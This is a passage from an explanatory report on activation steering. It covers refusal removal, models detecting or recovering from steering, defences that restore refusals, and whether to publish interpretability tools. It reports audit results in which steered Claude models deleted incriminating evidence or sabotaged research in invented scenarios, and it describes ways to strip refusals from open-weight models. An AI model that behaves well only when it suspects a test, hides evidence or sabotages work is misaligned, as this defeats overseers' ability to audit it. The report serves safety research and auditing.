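Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering had less effect on larger models. They built refusal vectors for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and measured how much each vector changed the probability of choosing the refusing answer to a multiple-choice question. They summarise the peak effect y for a model with x billion parameters as

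y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

This gives about 21 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9 at 13 billion and 8 at 70 billion. Nearly all the decline is between the two smaller models. A formula with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three declining results, so the good fit is no evidence that it would predict a fourth.

Ali and colleagues steered one layer at a time and didn't try stronger vectors for the larger models. Someone who controls the weights can steer several layers at once and use stronger vectors, and Arditi and colleagues had already removed most refusals from a model with 72 billion parameters. The decline therefore shows that a fixed method may work less well on a larger model, but not that the larger model is safe from steering.

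Other evidence suggests the opposite, though only for much smaller models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 23 groups of concepts on Pythia, a family of models built for research. Steering worked for 5 groups on the 160-million-parameter model and 9 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the average effect was about 3.4 times as large. Both measures levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models weren't necessarily easier to steer. Together, these studies don't support a general rule about size.

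### Recovery during a reply

A large model might also undo an intervention while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. For each of these topics, they chose a steering strength at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began its answer to a question about probability by describing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though it still brought in a law from optics.

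When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of replies, while the other four models, including Gemma 2 27B, did so in less than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 replies. The 70B model's rate rose to 14.8% with an added instruction to stop and return to the subject after going off-topic.

Only one of the five models had more than 27 billion parameters, and McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. The recovery rate also depends on how they set the steering strength. When they used the same strength for every topic instead of adjusting it for each one, the 70B model's rate of successful recovery peaked at 1.0%.

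The model doesn't need to detect the steering itself to recover. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the 70B model the opening of a steered, off-topic reply, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in the matching comparison. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to prompt a restart. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering, so the continuing intervention made corrections less successful.

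A recovery rate of 3.8% would hardly inconvenience someone misusing the model, who could discard the reply and try again. McKenzie and colleagues also tested only harmless topics, so they leave open whether a model steered to comply with a harmful request would stop halfway and refuse.

### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when they had been steered and to name the concept. Before this training, the models detected steering in 0 to 8% of trials. Afterwards, the best one, Qwen2.5 32B, detected it in 95.5% of trials with concepts not used in its training, and none of the models reported steering on unsteered input.

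Within a family, the larger model did better. Detection rose from 85.5% on Qwen2.5 7B to 95.5% on the 32B version, and from 43.3% on Llama 3 8B to 86.9% on the 70B version. But Gemma 2 9B reached 90.8%, more than Llama 3 70B, so size explains only part of the difference.

The trained Gemma model seldom flagged random vectors, but its training examples had included random vectors with instructions to report no injection, so this doesn't show that random vectors are naturally harder to detect. The models had learned to recognise vectors similar to those in their training, and almost never detected some concept vectors that pointed in other directions.

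Training models to detect steering also didn't protect them from it. The researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Detection training also weakened refusals. Qwen2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it, even without steering.

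A company could still use such reports to find unauthorised steering on its own servers, but somebody running a downloaded copy of the model could ignore them.

### Activations that return to a natural state

An experiment from October 2026 suggests why some disturbances have no lasting effect. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, took an activation x from ordinary text and rotated it towards another direction u without changing its length:

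γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, u is perpendicular to it, and θ is the angle of rotation. The researchers passed the rotated activations through several layers and measured how far the output moved for each small change in the angle. Near natural activations the output moved relatively little, so the layers pushed slightly different inputs closer together. The researchers call such a region a basin. Artificial activations outside the natural regions became more like natural ones as they passed through more layers.

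On this account, successful steering moves an activation across a boundary into another basin. In Llama 3 8B, refusals and compliant answers occupied different basins. Moving only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and the later tokens stayed in that basin without further steering.

The account also led to a better way of steering. To steer Llama from English to Chinese, the team chose a separate strength for each token so that its activation landed in the Chinese basin. On text not used for tuning, 6.6% of next tokens weren't Chinese, compared with 8.2% with the best fixed strength.

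This could explain a difference between the effects of steering and random noise. A small random push might leave the activations in their original basin, where later layers would correct the error, while a steering vector of the same length could move them into the next one. If larger models corrected errors more strongly, noise might fail on them while steering continued to work. But Finlayson and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and random directions sometimes stop models of that size from refusing.

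### Four cases

What a steering tool adds depends both on how well the crude method works and on how useful the model's answers are. If the share of useful answers is the same with either method, then

useful answers added = (answers with the tool − answers with the crude method) × useful share

In this example with invented numbers, steering gets answers to 80 of 100 harmful requests on every model. A crude method gets 70 on models where it works and 10 on models where it fails. 5% of the small model's answers and 50% of the large model's would help somebody do harm.

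| Model | Crude method | Answers with crude method | Answers with steering | Useful answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Works | 70 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Small | Fails | 10 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Large | Works | 70 | 80 | 5 |
| Large | Fails | 10 | 80 | 35 |

The tool adds by far the most when the model is capable and the crude method fails. An experiment on a small model that noise easily disrupts would measure a gain of 10 answers, nearly all of them useless. Someone who applied that result to a capable model that withstands noise would underestimate the useful gain by a factor of 70.

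Most of the small models in the noise and random-vector experiments belong in the first row. Qwen2.5 7B is closer to the second, at least for noise, because noise made it incoherent before it complied. Llama 3.1 70B probably belongs in the third, since a composite of random directions got harmful answers from it about half the time. This is the largest model in those experiments, so nobody has shown whether crude methods fail on the much larger open-weight models now available.

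The last row also assumes that steering works on the large model and that the person has no equally good alternative, such as fine-tuning or a copy someone has already modified.

A model's size is only a rough guide to its capability. RedMonk (2026) compares a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, released in July 2023, with a Granite model with 8 billion, released in May 2026. On the same school mathematics test, the Llama model scored 15% and the Granite model scored 93%. The test is easy and doesn't measure dangerous knowledge, but a misuser with a home computer can now run a much more capable model than in 2023. Results from old small models may therefore understate how much a misuser gains by removing refusals from new ones.

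### Where current open-weight models fall

Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag since January at four months on its general index of capability. That gap of 8 points was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a visual test of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

Cyber capabilities matter more for misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them in two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the two models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. It was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that required many steps.

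These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones, although some private tests may have used hosting services that made the open models perform worse. Even with a lag of eight months, capabilities now available only in closed models would reach people with white-box access within a year.

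A model fits the fourth case only if it is highly capable and also refuses. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark for exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It still trailed the best closed models by a wide margin. On 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20.

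Kimi K3 helped with this work "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For these tasks, a tool for removing refusals adds nothing over simply asking the model, whether or not noise would have worked. Moonshot has since released the weights.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models refuse harmful requests, but people can easily get copies that don't. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of such copies appeared after the release in August 2025. A new steering method would therefore have been more useful just after the release, before those copies existed.

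Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a modified version could be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it offered at most a marginal gain in biology.

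Open-weight models scored close to closed ones on some of these tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other open-weight models of the time performed comparably.

Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its 2026 models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models already offered. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. That baseline changes as new open-weight models are released, so the comparison doesn't show that the answers were harmless.

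Both companies assumed that users would remove the refusals and measured what the model could do afterwards, so their results depend much less on whether crude methods work. If a fully compliant model can't provide dangerous help, a steering tool that only removes refusals can't make it do so.

The fourth case is therefore quite narrow at present. It covers capable open-weight models that refuse reliably, resist crude methods and cost too much for most people to fine-tune, and it covers them only until somebody publishes a modified copy. The most capable closed models may also resist crude methods, but their customers can't normally steer them.

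It could widen if developers make open-weight models resistant to fine-tuning, because steering might still get past a safeguard designed to survive retraining. Tse and colleagues recommend that worst-case tests cover every kind of change a user could make, including steering, weight editing and merging models. They report that current safeguards typically fail against this range of changes.

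## How defensive value is weighed and publication decided

Researchers deciding whether to publish a steering method need to weigh how much it would add to misuse against how much it would help defenders. A method that adds a lot to misuse may still be worth publishing if it helps defenders even more, as disclosing many software vulnerabilities does. Researchers may also have reason to withhold a method that adds almost nothing to misuse if it would help companies build more powerful models before anybody knows how to control them.

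### When publication favours defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication gives attackers little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't understand and apply it. It therefore most helps attackers in a middle range of ability, who can use a method but couldn't have invented it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone".

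The same two conditions apply to defenders. The benefit to them also depends on how many people start working on a defence once they know about the problem, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get everybody to adopt it. Software flaws are relatively easy to defend against, because a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Publishing knowledge of uranium enrichment helps defenders even less, because knowing how a centrifuge is designed doesn't help anybody protect people from a nuclear explosion.

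Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They had text generators and faked voices in mind. They considered only security, and they say the other benefits of publication may outweigh a loss of security.

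With steering, the balance between defensive value and the risk of misuse depends on who runs the model. This table applies their factors to two results from earlier sections: people can remove refusals from downloaded models, and they can tamper with shared steering vectors.

| Factor | Removing refusals | Tampered vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers have managed without the research? | Mostly, by fine-tuning | Partly, by tampering with models or training data |
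| Did defenders already know of the problem? | Yes, from fine-tuning | Few had reason to suspect a vector for answering in Spanish |
| Does an effective defence exist? | Not for weights already in circulation | Yes, on the two small models tested |
| Who has to apply it? | The person misusing the model | The operator, who wants a safe model |

Refusal removal resembles the master keys, while tampered vectors are more like a software flaw. Publishing the result on tampered vectors probably helped defenders more, even though it described a new attack, because operators can test a vector before they use it.

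Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision and ask what policy a researcher would want the whole field to follow. Their rule avoids the problem of moving baselines, where each publication adds only a little to what is already public but the small increments add up.

### Steering a model that suspects a test

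Developers can use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an audit with 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. It never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to this suspicion. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for paired texts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. Steering away from any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. For some directions, it also made the model misbehave, in at most 8 or 9% of the scenarios. In one scenario,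 the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files.

Steering ten randomly chosen features at the same strength reduced mentions of testing less than steering the selected features did, and it caused no misbehaviour in about 1,000 attempts. Random directions can sometimes break a small model's refusals, but here the auditors needed directions that represented something specific. Interpretability research therefore gave them an ability that crude methods didn't.

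The results were fairly reassuring about Sonnet 4.5. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's was over 40%. In a test on financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero. A version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training was more sensitive to steering, and with some directions it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4.

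Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that didn't garble the text. It acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning and that some directions may represent ethical behaviour as well as suspicion of a test. The rates therefore show that suspicion contributed to good behaviour in some scenarios, but not how often the model would misbehave in real use.

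Anthropic has the weights and could have run this audit privately. Publishing the method let other people try it and look for its faults. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project at MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers. Hua's team trained models to act differently when being evaluated, which gives researchers a known difference to look for.

### Restoring refusals while a model answers

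Steering can also protect a model in use. Some attacks force the opening words of a reply, and the model then tends to continue instead of refusing. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) used the Jacobian lens to track two signals during these attacks, one based on words related to harm and the other on words related to refusal. As the forced opening grew longer, the refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless requests, while the harm signal stayed above it. The request's harmfulness was therefore still detectable in the activations when the model no longer refused.

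Their defence measures both signals just before the reply starts, in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. If neither is high enough, it leaves the model alone. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal:

target = ρ × max(refusal signal, harm signal)

The experiments used a strength ρ of 2 or 3. If the refusal signal is 1.5, the harm signal is 2 and ρ is 3, the target is 6. If the forced words then lower the refusal signal to 1, the defence adds enough of the refusal direction to raise it by 5. Once the model is writing freely, the defence corrects the signal only if it falls below its original value of 1.5. The full method makes this correction along several refusal directions and at many layers.

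Yang, Zhao and Li tested the defence on four small open-weight models. The table below gives the attack success rates on 313 harmful requests with a forced opening of 500 tokens. The two middle columns show results for simpler directions used in place of the lens's refusal directions.

| Model | No defence | Random directions | Difference of means | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
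| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7% | 59.1% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 11.5% |

The defence works very well on three of the models and less well on Qwen3 8B. But an ordinary difference-of-means direction achieves most of the same reduction in harmful answers, so the lens adds between 1.6 and 6.4 percentage points. On Gemma, even random directions were enough. That result may overstate how well random directions work, because the measure counts only harmful answers, and a model that produced gibberish would also score close to zero.

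A defence that made the model refuse everything would also score zero, so the effect on harmless requests matters. On one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals stayed at 7.6% on Llama and rose from 12.0% to 16.0% on Gemma and from 6.0% to 6.4% on Qwen3.5. On another test, refusals rose by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. A different defence, which required training on labelled safety data, protected Llama equally well but made Gemma refuse 60.4% of the harmless requests in the first test.

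These defences protect a model only if whoever runs it chooses to use them. A company hosting an open-weight model could install them for all its customers, but a person running their own copy can leave them out.

### Arguments for openness and restraint

The best-known public debate about openness in interpretability was mostly about whether the research might make AI more powerful faster than it makes AI safe, rather than about misuse. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) describe three ways this could happen. A finding might improve models directly, it might inspire others to design better ones, or interpretability tools might help developers test changes more quickly. They knew of no examples of the first and two of the second, both papers that drew on Anthropic's work on how models copy patterns from earlier in a text.

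Hobbhahn and Chan think publication is good unless it advances capabilities more than safety. Publishing lets more people build on the work, exposes mistakes, and helps newcomers get noticed. But nobody can take a finding back once it is published, and most people who work on machine learning care more about improving models than about making them safe. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect a few findings to account for most of the impact, so five harmless publications are little evidence that a major one will be harmless.

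The best argument for openness is that far more people work on making models powerful than on understanding them, so a published interpretability result speeds up the smaller group proportionally more. One participant in the discussion under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* adds that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small corrections. On this view, reaching more powerful AI six months sooner would be worth it if everybody could then look inside their models.

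For example, Yang, Zhao and Li built their defence with the Jacobian lenses that Anthropic had released, without modifying them. Outside researchers also failed to replicate some of Anthropic's results, which is useful information for anyone who might otherwise rely on the lens.

People who favor restraint in publishing argue that the same understanding makes a model both safer and more capable. One participant in the debate compares this to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. If so, interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far isn't very reassuring, because the field may not yet be good enough to have much effect on anything. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, notes that close study of attention mechanisms, the components that move information between tokens, has led to many fundamental improvements in models.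 He cites this as evidence that interpretability is useful, but it also supports concerns about publishing it.

Nate Soares, a researcher who has long warned about powerful AI, told Hobbhahn and Chan that he would ideally want a large interpretability community whose members share results only with each other and promise not to use them to make models more powerful. Soares says he wrote *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) mainly to keep people willing to discuss the trade-off, and he accepts that the reasons for openness might be stronger.

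A closed community is hard to set up. When asked in the discussion how it would work outside a single organisation, a supporter of closure said he mostly meant a single research group and had no better suggestion for independent researchers. Neel Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that the choice of what to study matters more than the choice of what to publish, since research that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing. Stephen Casper, whom they also consulted, made a similar point and added that methods for making models easier to interpret often make them less capable. Nanda's advice works only if researchers can foresee the harm before they do the research.

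The argument that safety and danger advance together is weaker for misuse than for capabilities. Removing refusals took little understanding of the model, and cheap methods for doing it are already public. Auditing a model for behaviour it shows only outside tests takes much more understanding. Further progress in interpretability will therefore probably help auditors more than people who just want harmful answers. The exception is secret manipulation, such as making a shopping assistant covertly favour certain products, where the person misusing the model also benefits from precision.

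### What steering papers say about misuse

Several steering papers discuss misuse, with varying amounts of evidence. Arditi and colleagues claim that their method makes misuse only marginally easier, and readers can check this because the paper compares the method with fine-tuning and older attacks. Wu and colleagues, who warn about manipulation, also compared methods, though on harmless concepts. Prompting did best in that comparison, so their warning applies at least as much to prompts.

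Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied which activations make the best steering vectors in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. In their ethics statement, they say that people could misuse steering to induce unwanted styles, refusals or incorrect outputs, and they recommend safety checks for practical systems. They also describe the experiments as controlled diagnostics and not "a deployment recipe", but that description doesn't limit what readers can do with the method. On Gemma 2 9B, the method raised the success rate from 60.1% to 86.3%. They compared it only with other ways of building a steering vector, so the result doesn't show whether a person could have got the same behaviour with a prompt.

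In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompt-based and optimisation-based attacks and found it substantially more effective at overcoming refusals. None of those attacks changed the model's weights, so the comparison doesn't cover attackers who can fine-tune the model.

An ethics statement would be more useful if it stated the baseline and its cost. Researchers who work on refusals often already have most of these figures.

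### Choices between full release and silence

Researchers can limit who sees their work or which parts of it they release. Hobbhahn and Chan rank the options by reach, from telling a few trusted colleagues, to posting on a specialist forum, to releasing a preprint, to presenting at a major conference. They recommend sharing fundamental insights with a small audience first, and publishing widely when a project only adds evidence for an earlier finding. They also consider detection methods such as probes less risky, because these seldom suggest better ways to build a model.

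Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish the parts of a release, which range from basic results to code, trained models and easy-to-use tools. Code helps less skilled people most, since skilled people can write their own from a description. Trained models help those who can't afford the training. Once a steering method is public, withholding a vector protects very little, because recalculating it takes minutes on a small model. Withholding the trained network behind a method like FLAS would protect more, because each base model needs its own network.

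Releasing an easy-to-use tool can do more to spread a method than publishing the original paper. The number of modified models grew fastest after the one-command tool appeared, more than a year after Arditi and colleagues' paper, although the tool accounts for only part of the increase. The person who automates a method can therefore face a harder decision about whether to publish than the people who discovered it.

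Delaying publication is useful when somebody can act in the meantime. In computer security, researchers usually warn the company responsible and often wait about a month before they publish. OpenAI adapted this practice in 2019 when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Two master's students then replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that holding it back was futile. For steering, advance notice makes sense if the weakness is in a hosted service, because the provider can add filters or withdraw a feature. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people have already downloaded, but it can protect the next model better.

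Researchers can also give access only to people who apply. Grover's developers first sent the larger versions of the model, which was built to imitate fake news, to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later. Another option is to publish a defence along with the attack, as Aidakhmetov and colleagues did with tampered vectors. This is often better when operators can fix the weakness, since they get the warning and the remedy together.

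### Assessing the release of the Jacobian lens

Anthropic published a paper and code for the Jacobian lens. It also worked with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, on an interactive demo that uses open-weight models. The decision to release these can be assessed in the following steps.

1. **Establish what each part gives to whom.** The paper contains the formula, which is enough for a skilled programmer. The code saves such a person some work, and the ready-made lenses save computing. The demo lets anybody with a browser see readouts from a few open-weight models. No part of the release gives outsiders access to Claude's activations.

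2. **Compare each likely misuse with the best existing method.** For removing refusals, people already have fine-tuning, a one-command tool and thousands of modified copies, so the lens adds almost nothing. For recovering private text from activations, other methods can return the exact prompt, while the lens returns a list of related words. It may save some effort for a person who wants to steer a model towards a concept, but a prompt is usually easier still. The largest uncertainty is about behaviour that is hard to describe in a prompt, where nobody has measured the gain.

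3. **Hold the defensive gains to the same standard.** Compared with no defence at all, restoring refusals with the lens cut the success of attacks with long forced openings by 79 to 92 points. The fairer comparison is with an ordinary refusal direction, and there the gain was 1.6 to 6.4 points. The lens also helped Anthropic investigate how suspicion of a test affects Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the company had already found such an effect with sparse autoencoders. Outside auditors may gain more, since a lens takes far less data and computing to build than a sparse autoencoder.

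4. **Check that defenders can put the gains to use.** A hosting company can install a lens-based defence centrally, and an auditor can use the lens on any open-weight model. Neither can protect copies that other people run for themselves.

5. **Include harms other than misuse.** The lens might help developers find out why a model reasons badly and so build a stronger one. Hobbhahn and Chan also warn that companies could train their models against published safety tests. A developer that trained a model until its readouts looked harmless could make the lens useless as a warning. This is a serious cost, but secrecy would only partly avoid it, because the company that invented a tool can also train against it.

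6. **Consider a narrower release.** Publishing the paper without the code would have delayed competent programmers only briefly, since the formula is short and the computing is cheap. Leaving out the demo would have excluded people with no programming skill, who can do little harm by looking at a list of words. A delay would have protected nobody, because the lens doesn't expose a particular flaw that a company could fix in the meantime.

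7. **Look at the whole series of releases.** The lens adds little to what was public in mid-2026, but a fair assessment should also count it together with steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and automated tools for editing weights. Following Shevlane and Dafoe, the question is whether every interpretability group should release similar tools. For tools that mainly read activations, the answer is probably yes. It is less clear for packaged tools that alter a model, because these can turn a method for specialists into one for everybody.

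8. **Decide, and say what would change the decision.** On this evidence, Anthropic was right to release the code and the demo. The defensive gain is modest, but the known misuse gain is smaller, and the narrower options would have protected hardly anybody. A controlled comparison could overturn this judgement if people with the lens secretly changed a model's behaviour, or got past a safeguard built to survive fine-tuning, when equally skilled people without it could not. Anthropic couldn't withdraw the lens by then, so the finding would mainly affect whether researchers release the next tool of this kind.
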